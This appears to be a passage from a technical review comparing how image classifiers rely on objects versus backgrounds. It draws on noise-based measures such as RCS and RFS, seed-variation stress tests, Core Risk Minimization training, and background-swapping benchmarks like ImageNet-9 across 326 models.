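Swin-Tiny's core accuracy is 7 points higher than the ResNet-50's, but its RCS is only half as high. Someone who expects noisy images would prefer Swin-Tiny because it is more accurate with noise in either region. The ResNet-50 would be the better choice if it matters more that the model relies on the object rather than its surroundings, which is what RCS measures.

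The second pair, Wide ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, avoids most of this conflict. The two models have similar general resistance to noise, with averages of 87.4% and 89.3%. Noise on the object lowers Wide ResNet-50's accuracy by 11.7 points and DeiT-Small's by 6.0. Noise outside the object lowers DeiT-Small's accuracy by 1.6 points and slightly raises Wide ResNet-50's. Both measures therefore favour Wide ResNet-50, and general resistance to noise cannot explain its advantage. This pair is better evidence than the original one that equally accurate models can rely on different parts of the image, although the two models differ by only 1.9 points in core accuracy.

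RCS corrects for noise only approximately. The correction would be exact only if models that rely equally on the object had the same ratio of error rates, whatever their resistance to noise, and nothing guarantees this. RCS also counts errors that noise did not cause. Inception-V4 mislabels 12.45% of the unaltered images, and such errors raise both error rates and pull their ratio towards 1.

A model with a high RCS can still be inaccurate. ViT-T/16, a very small model, has the highest RCS of the transformers (0.52), but its clean accuracy is 61.06% and its core accuracy only 36.81%. Its RCS is high because its accuracy is just 11.73% when noise is added to the object.

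### Testing on images from the training set

All of the classifiers except the CLIP models were trained on the test images, which come from ImageNet's training set. The images are also unusually clear examples of their classes. For each of a class's five neurons, Singla and colleagues selected the 65 images that activated it most strongly, then merged the five selections. The "clean accuracy" here is therefore a different measure from the accuracy developers usually report, and it partly reflects how closely a model has fitted its training images.

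Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without the test images. Its clean accuracy on them was 74.37%, compared with 92.22% for the ready-made ResNet-50, and its core accuracy was 52.02%, compared with 84.47%. Part of the difference comes from how they trained the model, with only 15 passes through the data and without the usual random alterations of the images. Still, the results suggest that the ready-made models would score considerably lower on new photographs.

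Prior exposure to the images also changes how the models rank. VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014, usually scores about ten points below EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet's validation images, but in this comparison its clean accuracy is 91.03%, almost four points higher than EfficientNet-B4's.

The original pair no longer ties on ordinary validation images, where EfficientNet-B4 is about 3.2 points more accurate than Inception-V4. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, lists an accuracy of 83.38% for EfficientNet-B4. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, lists 80.21% for Inception-V4 in its *googlenet-v4-tf* model description. Inception-V4 closed this gap on the reused training images, where its accuracy is 7.3 points higher than on the validation images, compared with 3.8 points higher for EfficientNet-B4.

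These figures may not belong to the same trained versions that Singla and colleagues tested. Developers have released several versions of many designs, and the versions can differ in accuracy. *Recent Changes* (2021), a log of updates to timm, lists three versions of EfficientNet-B3 with accuracies between 81.6% and 82.1%, but two versions of Wide ResNet-50 at 78.5% and 81.5%. The difference of 3.2 points is therefore an estimate.

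A developer who chose between EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 by their published validation accuracy would have picked EfficientNet-B4, which also has the higher core accuracy, so the ordinary test would not have misled them. The other close pairs might not tie on new images either, because their clean accuracy also comes from reused images. The comparison shows that models with equal accuracy on familiar images can respond very differently to noise. To show the same for models that tie on new images, researchers would need masks for the validation set.

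### Why noise made EfficientNet-B4 more accurate

EfficientNet-B4 labelled more images correctly after the researchers added noise to the surroundings, so its core accuracy is 3.98 points higher than its clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50 also gained 3.12 points, ResNet-34 gained 0.43 and Wide ResNet-50 gained 0.27. The other 38 models lost accuracy, as one would expect. Singla and colleagues do not explain the gains.

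EfficientNet-B4's high core accuracy fits poorly with one possible explanation, that the noise hid misleading surroundings, such as the cloudy sky that led a network to classify a fireboat as an airship. Nearly all the other models did worse when noise covered the same surroundings, so EfficientNet-B4 would have to be unusually prone to errors caused by backgrounds.

Alternatively, EfficientNet-B4's clean accuracy may have been too low because the images were the wrong size. The model normally works with large images. Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b4.aa_in1k* lists 380 by 380 pixels for one trained copy, and *Update model config and README* lists 320 pixels in training and 384 in testing for another. The masks in Salient ImageNet, however, are for images 224 pixels wide. Singla and colleagues do not state the input size for the 42 models, but if they used 224 pixels throughout,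 objects would have been much smaller than in EfficientNet-B4's training images.

Image size can affect accuracy. Hugging Face's *Results* lists each model's accuracy at that model's own image size, such as 300 pixels for EfficientNet-B3 and 224 for some others. In *Recent Changes*, the same trained ResNet-50 variant scored 82.35% on images 320 pixels wide and 81.52% on images 256 pixels wide. Going from 380 to 224 pixels is a larger change and could lower accuracy more.

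EfficientNet-B0 is a much smaller model of the same family and normally takes images of 224 pixels. Its accuracy on the validation images is more than five points lower than EfficientNet-B4's, but in the comparison by Singla and colleagues it is 2.3 points higher (89.52% against 87.18%). A wrong image size for EfficientNet-B4 would help explain this reversal, though so would a difference in how closely the two models fitted their training images.

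Image size does not fully explain the gain from noise. A wrong size would lower accuracy on clean and noisy images alike, unless noise makes up for part of the mismatch. ResNeXt-50 gained almost as much as EfficientNet-B4, although its usual input is 224 pixels wide. Inception-V4, which normally takes images 299 pixels wide, lost 5.62 points. The cause remains uncertain, and repeating the test at several image sizes, with and without noise, would help to find it.

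If the researchers did use each model's preferred size, enlarging a noisy image from 224 to 380 pixels would have spread each noisy pixel over several new ones, which could make the noise easier to ignore. Models with large inputs would then appear more resistant to noise for reasons unrelated to how they use objects and surroundings.

### Differences between groups of models

Singla and colleagues also found that the average RCS was 0.41 for the convolutional networks and 0.23 for the transformers, and concluded that transformers depend more on spurious features. Other tests of background reliance give mixed results.

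ViT-B/32 resists noise well everywhere, but relative to that resistance it depends more on the surroundings than the ResNet-50 does. Measuring the accuracy lost to noise in only one region would have given a different impression. On the "mountain tent" and "catamaran" images, for example, the two models had the same clean accuracy, and ViT-B/32 lost less than half as much accuracy as the ResNet-50 when noise was added to a spurious feature. But ViT-B/32 also loses less accuracy when noise is added to the object, 13.0 points on average against 34.6 for the ResNet-50.

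The difference between the groups may owe as much to training as to design. Among models trained with the self-supervised methods DINO and MoCo-v3, transformers and ResNets have similar RCS. Self-supervised training lowered average RCS by 0.15 for ResNets and raised it by 0.10 for transformers. But among the CLIP models, which all learned from images paired with text, the ResNets average 0.25 and the transformers 0.13.

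Singla and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they present as conjectures that need further experiments. The first is that transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. The second is that developers often train transformers on heavily altered copies of each photograph, and the alterations may damage the object and so teach the model to use the object's surroundings. Patch size also seems to matter. In the original ViT models, increasing it from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the average RCS from 0.29 to 0.19.

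The zero-shot CLIP transformers have the lowest RCS, at 0.14 and 0.12, partly because they were not trained on ImageNet's labels and so make more errors on unaltered images. When noise covers the object, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 lose almost the same accuracy (17.7 and 17.2 points). When noise covers the surroundings instead, CLIP loses 7.3 points and the ordinary model loses 5.2. CLIP seems to depend somewhat more on the surroundings, but comparing RCS alone (0.14 against 0.27) would exaggerate the difference.

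Adversarial training lowered the average RCS of the ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. This may seem surprising, because its purpose is to make models more reliable. The fall comes entirely from the models trained against the stronger attacks, in which the permitted change to each image was three times as large:

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial, weaker attacks | 0.42 | 0.48 |
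| Adversarial, stronger attacks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

With weaker attacks, RCS stayed the same or rose slightly. The ResNet-50 trained this way had nearly the same clean accuracy (91.66% against 92.22%) and core accuracy (84.56% against 84.47%) as the standard one. With stronger attacks, its clean accuracy fell to 81.98% and its core accuracy to 76.90%.

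## Same architecture, same accuracy: random seeds and a changed training objective

Singla and colleagues compared 42 classifiers that differ in design and training, and most had learned from the test images. Either fact could explain part of the differences in core accuracy. Two other experiments avoid most of this problem by training the same architecture repeatedly on the same photographs. One varies little more than the random numbers used in training, and the other changes the training objective to discourage the classifier from using an object's surroundings.

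### Underspecification and stress tests

The internal settings (weights) of a neural network start at random values, training uses the images in random order, and most training procedures also crop or flip them at random. A random seed is a number that fixes these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks even if everything else is the same.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used repeated runs to study what they call underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

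They illustrate the idea with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. The forecast from a model fitted to early counts therefore depends on where the fitting procedure starts.

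Underspecification differs from a conflict between test accuracy and the intended behaviour. Such a conflict can arise when doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, because a classifier trained on photographs of the lesions can become more accurate by using the ink. A new seed will not remove this fault, because the most accurate models all share it. In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault would score just as well, and chance determines whether training produces such a model. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for differences between identically trained models, as well as for a drop in accuracy that all of them shared.

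They used stress tests to find such differences. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to check a behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure. It may use images from a new source, a single subgroup of the test set, or altered copies of the same image. Core accuracy is a stress test of the last kind.

### ImageNet models that differ in their seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between models. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times. These runs differed in seed and in how the researchers drew the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

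The researchers then used two stress tests. ImageNet-C contains copies of the validation images with artificial damage, and the researchers used the strongest level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, and 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet.

| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | BiT, mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
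|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

For ResNet-50, the spread in accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on unaltered ones. Validation accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on the damaged images, and the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

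Some spread would appear even among equally good models, because each makes its errors on different images. If errors on different images were independent, the standard deviation for a test set of n images and an accuracy of a could be at most

√(a × (1 − a) / n)

With 50,000 images, this is never more than 0.22 points. The spreads for pixelation, contrast and motion blur are well above this limit for both architectures, so some models classify images with such damage more accurately than others. The spread for brightness is slightly above the limit for ResNet-50 and within it for BiT. On unaltered images, the spread is no larger than chance could produce.

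D'Amour and colleagues compared the observed spread on ObjectNet with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the models. The observed spread was larger than chance would explain for both ResNet-50 (p = 0.002) and BiT (p < 0.001), but not on the ordinary validation images (p = 0.20 and p = 0.47, respectively).

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, estimated the size of the real differences by training 1,000 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seed. The method subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce:

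real variance = n / (n − 1) × (observed variance − variance from independent errors)

The resulting standard deviation was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The models differ more on unfamiliar images, but usually by a fraction of a point. A model that did well on the drawings was no more likely than others to do well on ObjectNet.

Developers also cannot find a better model by training many times and keeping the one with the highest test score. Jordan tried this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by splitting its test set in half. The quarter of the models that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

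Random seeds explain little of the accuracy that models lose on ObjectNet. The 50 ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different seeds were about 50 points less accurate there than on ImageNet, but the standard deviation between them was only 0.2 points. Their evidence for underspecification is stronger for pixelation, where the choice of seed could change accuracy by several points.

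These stress tests also do not separate the object from its surroundings. Pixelation damages both, and ObjectNet changes the object's position as well as the setting. The tests show that equally accurate models can behave differently, but those models may still rely on the object to the same degree.

### Retina and skin photographs

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that detects the eye disease diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies on images from four types of camera, varying only the random starting weights. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between the models on 287 images from a fifth type of camera than on the 3,712 images of the standard test set.

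Smaller test sets give noisier results, but the difference in size is unlikely to explain this (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth. A clinic that bought a new camera could therefore get different risk estimates from two models that had seemed interchangeable.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, again with different random starting weights, and measured accuracy separately for each Fitzpatrick skin type. To estimate the effect of chance, they shuffled the skin types among the images and recalculated the spread in accuracy between models.

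| Skin type | Images | Probability of so large a spread by chance |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the spread for type IV seems larger than chance would produce. With four tests, however, the probability that at least one result would be this extreme by chance is about 11%. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

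Variation between seeds also affects claims that one training method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it to a statistical model of such claims in medical imaging:

variance of the difference = variance from the test images + δ(A)² + δ(B)²

Here δ(A) and δ(B) are the standard deviations between seeds for methods A and B. A larger test set reduces the first term but not the other two. If both standard deviations are 1 point, the difference between one model trained with A and one trained with B has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however many test images there are. In their simulations, Sanchez and colleagues needed a difference of more than 3 points to be confident that one method was better.

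This threshold is probably too strict for large test sets. The seed variation came from studies with only 16 to 188 test images, where independent errors alone produce a large spread. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation on larger sets, although it may remain substantial within subgroups.

### Whether seeds change what a model relies on

The most direct evidence on seeds and core accuracy comes from the ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues trained four times without the test images. The spread between runs was 0.67 points for clean accuracy and 1.95 points for core accuracy. Core accuracy therefore seems to vary more, but four runs give only a rough estimate, and their clean accuracies were not exactly equal.

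Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, examined the question with many more models, training 100 networks for each setting. They varied either the starting weights, the order of the data, or the neurons switched off at random during training. Their image experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For pairs of networks that gave an image the same label, they compared maps of how much each part of the image contributed to the answer.

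They found that similarly accurate networks can rely on different features. The source of randomness they varied mattered less for images than for tabular data. But such maps are indirect evidence, and Apicella and colleagues caution that the maps do not establish what causes a network's answer. The comparison also does not distinguish core from spurious features, so two networks could differ only in which part of the object they use.

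Changing the seed may also miss many of the possible models. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note that different starting weights do not always give significantly different models. They instead trained several models together and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the image. For each pair of models, the penalty is

penalty = cos²(angle between the two gradients)

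A gradient shows how a model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The penalty is zero when the two models' gradients are at right angles, so a small change that strongly affects one model has little effect on the other. Another penalty kept the models from relying on changes that rarely occur in natural images.

Teney and colleagues applied this to questions about photographs, such as whether a man is wearing glasses. They obtained three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues. The training data can therefore allow several solutions even when results vary little between seeds, and researchers may have to change the training objective to find them.

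### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues changed the objective with a method they call Core Risk Minimization. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Core Risk Minimization instead reduces the average loss on images with noise outside the core features:

minimise the average of loss(f(x + z × (1 − c)), y)

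Here f is the network, x the image, y its correct label, c the core mask and z the random noise. The average covers all training images and all possible draws of the noise. The image is unchanged where the mask is 1. If an image has no mask, setting c to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training.

Averaging over every possible draw of noise would take too much computation, so the researchers tried two approximations. In the first, they drew a single noise pattern each time the network processed an image. When they did this throughout training, the networks adapted too closely to the noise and lost accuracy on clean images, so the researchers left a random selection of batches, for example half, without noise.

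The second approximation adds no noise. It penalises the network if small changes outside the core mask would affect the loss:

penalty = sum over all pixels of ((1 − c) × change in loss per unit change in the pixel)²

They trained ResNet-50 networks with each approximation and with both together. The table gives averages over four runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
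|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise outside the mask | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

With both approximations, core accuracy rose by 11.84 points and clean accuracy by 0.58 points. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain in core accuracy is between six and seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The increase in RCS, from 0.624 to 0.759, is nearly four times its standard error. The small rise in clean accuracy could be due to chance.

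General resistance to noise explains less of this gain than of EfficientNet-B4's lead over Inception-V4. The average of core and spurious accuracy rose by 4.3 points, while half the gap between them grew by 7.5 points, so most of the gain came from the wider gap.

This comparison is better controlled than the one between ready-made models, because all the networks have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, and none had seen the test images. The researchers also repeated each kind of training, which gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance. Networks with the same architecture can have nearly the same clean accuracy on new images but very different core accuracy. However, the networks trained with the new method had extra information, because the masks showed them where the object was.

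### Noise in both training and testing

The main weakness of this result is that training and testing used the same kind of noise. In both, Singla and colleagues added normally distributed noise outside core masks made from the same set of neurons. A network that has learned to ignore such noise should do well in the test even if it still relies on the object's surroundings when they contain no noise. It might even learn to find the object by looking for the part of the image without noise.

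The networks trained with only the gradient penalty provide a partial check, since their training included no noise. Their core accuracy was 2.35 points higher than with ordinary training and their RCS was 0.009 higher, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The large gains appeared only when the researchers also trained with noise.

A later test applied Core Risk Minimization to a ResNet-50 and to the transformer DeiT-Small, retraining only the final layer of each. It used Hard ImageNet, a dataset of the 15 ImageNet classes for which workers had found no core feature. Reliance on the surroundings was measured in several ways. One was to cover the object and check how often the model still chose the original label. Lower accuracy on these covered images suggests less reliance on the surroundings. Another was to measure how much the pixels with the strongest gradients overlap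 with the object.

| Measure | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, new method | DeiT-Small, ordinary | DeiT-Small, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94.25% | 92.91% | 96.79% | 96.39% |
| Accuracy with object greyed out | 75.94% | 76.20% | 84.22% | 81.02% |
| Accuracy with grey box over object | 69.39% | 69.12% | 80.48% | 78.74% |
| Accuracy with object tiled over | 67.38% | 68.32% | 81.15% | 80.75% |
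| RFS, weaker noise | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| RFS, stronger noise | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Overlap of gradients with object | 18.44% | 20.43% | 20.90% | 21.57% |

The clearest gains are in RFS, which also uses noise. Gradients overlapped slightly more with the object, but the method directly penalises gradients outside it. With the object covered, the ResNet-50 still chose the original label about as often as before, while DeiT-Small did so 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points less often. These classes have only about 750 validation images in total, so if the scores come from those images, one point is seven or eight images.

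Measures of reliance on the surroundings can also move in opposite directions. When the researchers instead retrained the ResNet-50's final layer on a balanced mix of photographs with and without the usual cue, its accuracy with the object covered fell by 0.7 to 2.4 points, an improvement, but its RFS at the weaker noise level worsened from −0.18 to −0.27.

The gains from Core Risk Minimization therefore carried over only partly to measures that do not resemble its training. This test of the method is limited because the earlier layers, which detect the features, stayed the same. Retraining the whole network might have a larger effect. Researchers could check this by testing the ResNet-50 networks from the main experiment on images with new backgrounds or with the object removed.

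### Two accurate classifiers of glasses

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) changed one realistic feature at a time to test two classifiers that detect whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. They fully fine-tuned one, a ResNet-50, which had an accuracy of 99.70%. They trained only the final layers of the other, a transformer called SWAG, which had an accuracy of 99.17%.

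They used an image generator whose internal channels each control a feature of a face, such as the glasses, the eyebrows or the lighting. They changed one channel at a time and recorded those that substantially reduced a classifier's confidence. A second AI model, which processes both images and text, then judged whether each change affected the glasses. The relevance ratio is

relevance ratio = influential channels that affect the glasses / all influential channels

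Among channels that mattered for more than one face, the ratio was 0.65 (68/104) for the ResNet-50 and 0.41 (39/95) for SWAG. Of the irrelevant features, the ResNet-50 responded to details such as eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting.

This supports, without noise, the idea that accurate classifiers can rely on different features. But the two classifiers differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference. Their accuracies are also less similar than they look, since SWAG makes almost three times as many errors (0.83% against 0.30%). The ratio counts channels without weighing how strongly each one affects the answer. It also depends on how well the generator separates features, and changing one feature sometimes slightly altered others.

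Chen and colleagues also compared a ResNet-50 before and after retraining its final layer on a mix of original photographs and generated faces, with labels corrected where needed. Accuracy stayed at 99.7% on the ordinary test set but rose from 93.5% to 100% on held-out generated faces near the border between "glasses" and "no glasses". As with Core Risk Minimization, however, the special test closely resembled the new training data, because the same generator had produced both sets of faces.

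## Noisy and swapped backgrounds: RIVAL10, ImageNet-9 and a study of 326 classifiers

Singla and colleagues took their masks from the neurons of a single network, so a fault in that network could affect every comparison they made. Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar noise test with hand-drawn masks. Other researchers replace the background with one from a different photograph, which tests more directly whether a classifier uses information from the background. Noise and swapped backgrounds lead to different conclusions about several models, and about transformers as a group.

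### RIVAL10

RIVAL10, the dataset with hand-drawn masks, contains about 26,500 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Each class merges two ImageNet classes, so "ship" covers ocean liners and container ships. Mechanical Turk workers outlined both the objects and attributes such as wheels, wings and beaks. On check images with known correct outlines, the workers' outlines had an average overlap of 0.745 with the correct ones (the shared area divided by the combined area).

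Moayeri and colleagues tested 17 models, including ResNets, transformers and CLIP models. They kept each trained network fixed and fitted a new final layer for the ten classes. Each model then labelled more than 90% of about 5,000 test images correctly. The researchers added noise to the object and the background separately, at seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They compared the models by RFS, the version of RCS for whole objects and backgrounds.

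Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, followed by a ResNet-50 trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR. These models were also the least accurate of the 17, at 91.8% to 93.9%, so part of the difference in RFS may reflect accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues argue that accuracies above 90% essentially control for classification ability, but the least accurate model made about 30 times as many errors as the most accurate one (8.2% against 0.26%).

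Accuracy is probably not the whole explanation, because ResNets trained against weaker attacks also had a much lower RFS than standard ones, even though the ResNet-50 among them was 97.3% accurate. This conflicts with the results on Salient ImageNet, where only training against the stronger attacks lowered RCS. The two studies used different masks, classes and noise levels, any of which could explain the conflict.

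The fairest comparison at nearly equal accuracy is between two families of transformers, ViT and DeiT. The small versions were 99.0% and 99.3% accurate, and the base versions 99.6% and 99.7%, but the DeiT models had a much lower RFS. They were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with heavily altered copies of each photograph, while the ViT models were first trained on a much larger collection. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the alterations made the DeiT models more sensitive to backgrounds, but the difference in training data could also have contributed.

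The ranking also depended on the strength of the noise, so a comparison at a single strength can favour either transformers or ResNets. With weak noise, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise grew stronger, the transformers' RFS rose while the ResNets' stayed about the same.

Moayeri and colleagues found nearly the same trends when they added equal total noise to the two regions, so the size of the regions does not explain their results. Equalizing the total noise had changed the results for some classes in Salient ImageNet.

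### Differences between classes, and saliency maps

RFS also varied greatly between classes. The researchers measured this by calculating RFS for single images, using the probability that a model gave to the correct class instead of accuracy. For ships and birds, noise in the background often lowered this probability more than noise on the object did. The ViT models were an exception, with a high RFS for every class examined.

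A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer, and developers often inspect these maps to check what a classifier relies on. Moayeri and colleagues made maps with GradCAM, a common method, and measured how well they matched the objects. The average match was similar across models whose RFS differed widely. Even the adversarially trained ResNets, which had the lowest RFS, had maps that matched the objects well. A developer who compared models by their maps alone could have missed the differences that appeared under noise.

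The maps were more useful for finding suspect cues within a class. When the researchers sorted images by how poorly the map matched the object, they found ship images where the map highlighted water and coasts, and bird images where it highlighted twigs and bird feeders.

They also replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The adversarially trained ResNets and the SimCLR model lost the most accuracy, as their low RFS suggests, while the transformers did well. They then retrained each model's final layer on images with grey backgrounds, and only the transformers reached a high accuracy. The transformers' earlier layers therefore seem to supply enough information about the object to classify it without the background.

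Most models did not depend much on any single part of the object. Greying out one attribute, such as the wheels of a car, usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The CLIP ResNets had the largest average drop, about 3.5 points.

RIVAL10 has two limits that affect all these results. Its photographs come from ImageNet, so most of the models had been trained on many of the test images. Its ten classes are also easy to tell apart. Moayeri and colleagues note that on a harder task, models might rely on backgrounds less, because shortcuts stop working, or more, because any extra clue helps.

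### How the background-swapping test works

Because noise may simply disturb a classifier, a loss of accuracy does not show that the classifier was using the background to choose a label. The comparison of same-class and random backgrounds by Xiao and colleagues addresses this. It uses ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. The version called Mixed-Same puts each object on a background from its own class, for example an insect on the background of another insect photograph. Mixed-Rand uses backgrounds from random classes. The background gap is

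gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

If a model labels 90% of the Mixed-Same images and 80% of the Mixed-Rand images correctly, the gap is 10 points. A random background removes a helpful cue and often adds a misleading one, and the gap combines both effects.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. They also found that training on images whose backgrounds carry no information about the label can reduce this reliance.

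### Object focus in 326 classifiers

The largest recent test of this kind is by Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They applied nine measures to 326 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Besides accuracy, they measured resistance to adversarial attacks, to image damage and to unfamiliar kinds of image, and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They also measured how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes, reliance on shape instead of texture, the number of parameters (internal settings) and object focus. Object focus uses the two versions of ImageNet-9:

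object focus = 1 − gap

A model with an object focus of 0.93 loses 7 points of accuracy when random backgrounds replace same-class ones. A model that guessed at random would have the same accuracy on both versions, and so a perfect object focus of 1. Hesse and colleagues' summary of the measure as the fraction of decisions based on the foreground is therefore not quite right, and the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

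Across the 326 models, object focus had a rank correlation of 0.72 with validation accuracy, the highest of the eight measures compared with accuracy. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has an accuracy of 57% and loses 20 points when backgrounds are randomized. EVA02-B, one of the most accurate models in the study, has an accuracy of 88% and loses 3 points. These accuracies were measured on ImageNet's validation images, whereas the comparison of 42 classifiers used training images.

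Part of this correlation would arise even if accurate models used backgrounds in the same way as others. Suppose one model mislabels 10% of the Mixed-Same images and 20% of the Mixed-Rand images, and a better model makes half as many errors, 5% and 10%. The gap falls from 10 to 5 points, so object focus rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But both models make twice as many errors with random backgrounds as with same-class ones, and a ratio such as RCS would be the same for both. The smaller gap still benefits users, because unusual backgrounds cause fewer new errors, but it does not show that the better model relies more on the object relative to its overall error rate.

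### Equal accuracy, different object focus

Even with a rank correlation of 0.72, models of similar accuracy can differ greatly. The table shows four pairs of models from the per-model results of Hesse and colleagues. The two models in each pair have the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

| Accuracy | Model with lower object focus | Points lost to random backgrounds | Model with higher object focus | Points lost to random backgrounds |
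|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | RegNetY-400MF | 14 | DenseNet-121 | 8 |
| 78% | EfficientNet-B0 | 11 | Wide ResNet-50 | 6 |
| 80% | RegNetY-8GF | 9 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 5 |
| 85% | EfficientNet-B4, trained partly on unlabelled images | 8 | DINOv2 ViT-B, fine-tuned | 3 |

The six models in the first three pairs are all convolutional networks that learned only from ImageNet's labels, yet one model in each pair loses almost twice as much accuracy as the other. This is good evidence that two classifiers with the same accuracy on new images can depend on backgrounds to different degrees. The size of these differences is less certain, because the study gives no error margins for single models and the pairs are extreme cases from a large set, which makes it more likely that chance has exaggerated the differences.

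Across all the models with 80% accuracy, object focus has a wider range, from 0.89 to 0.97. A ResNet-50 trained with a long modern procedure called A1 has the lowest value, and SigLIP-L, which learned from images paired with text, has the highest. Among the models with 75% accuracy, the range is 0.87 to 0.95, apart from a DINO ResNet-50 at 0.69.

The values for the DINO and A1 networks may be unreliable. On images with artificial damage, the DINO ResNet-50 kept only 3% of its ordinary accuracy and the A1 ResNet-50 only 5%, compared with 51% for a standard ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the A1 procedure makes models fit the training images too closely. But in the comparison of 42 classifiers, a DINO ResNet-50 still labelled 61% to 81% of the images correctly under noise, which is hard to reconcile with so large a drop. Another possible explanation is a mistake in how these models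 were run, such as in how the images were prepared.

Differences between training methods also shrink on closer inspection. Thirteen self-supervised models with only the final layer trained on labels had an average object focus of 0.88 and an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 0.93 and 81% for similar supervised models. The DINO ResNet-50 and four models with an accuracy of 67% or less account for the whole difference in object focus. These five average 0.79, while the other eight average 0.93, the same as the supervised group. When developers retrained whole self-supervised networks on ImageNet's labels, average object focus was 0.95, slightly higher than the 0.93 of comparable supervised models, and average accuracy was also higher.

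### The same models under noise and with new backgrounds

Several models appear both in this study and in the noise comparison by Singla and colleagues. The table combines the two sets of results, although the studies may have used different trained copies of these models.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Object focus | RCS under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83% | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 80% | 0.94 | 0.28 |
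| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.93 | 0.46 |
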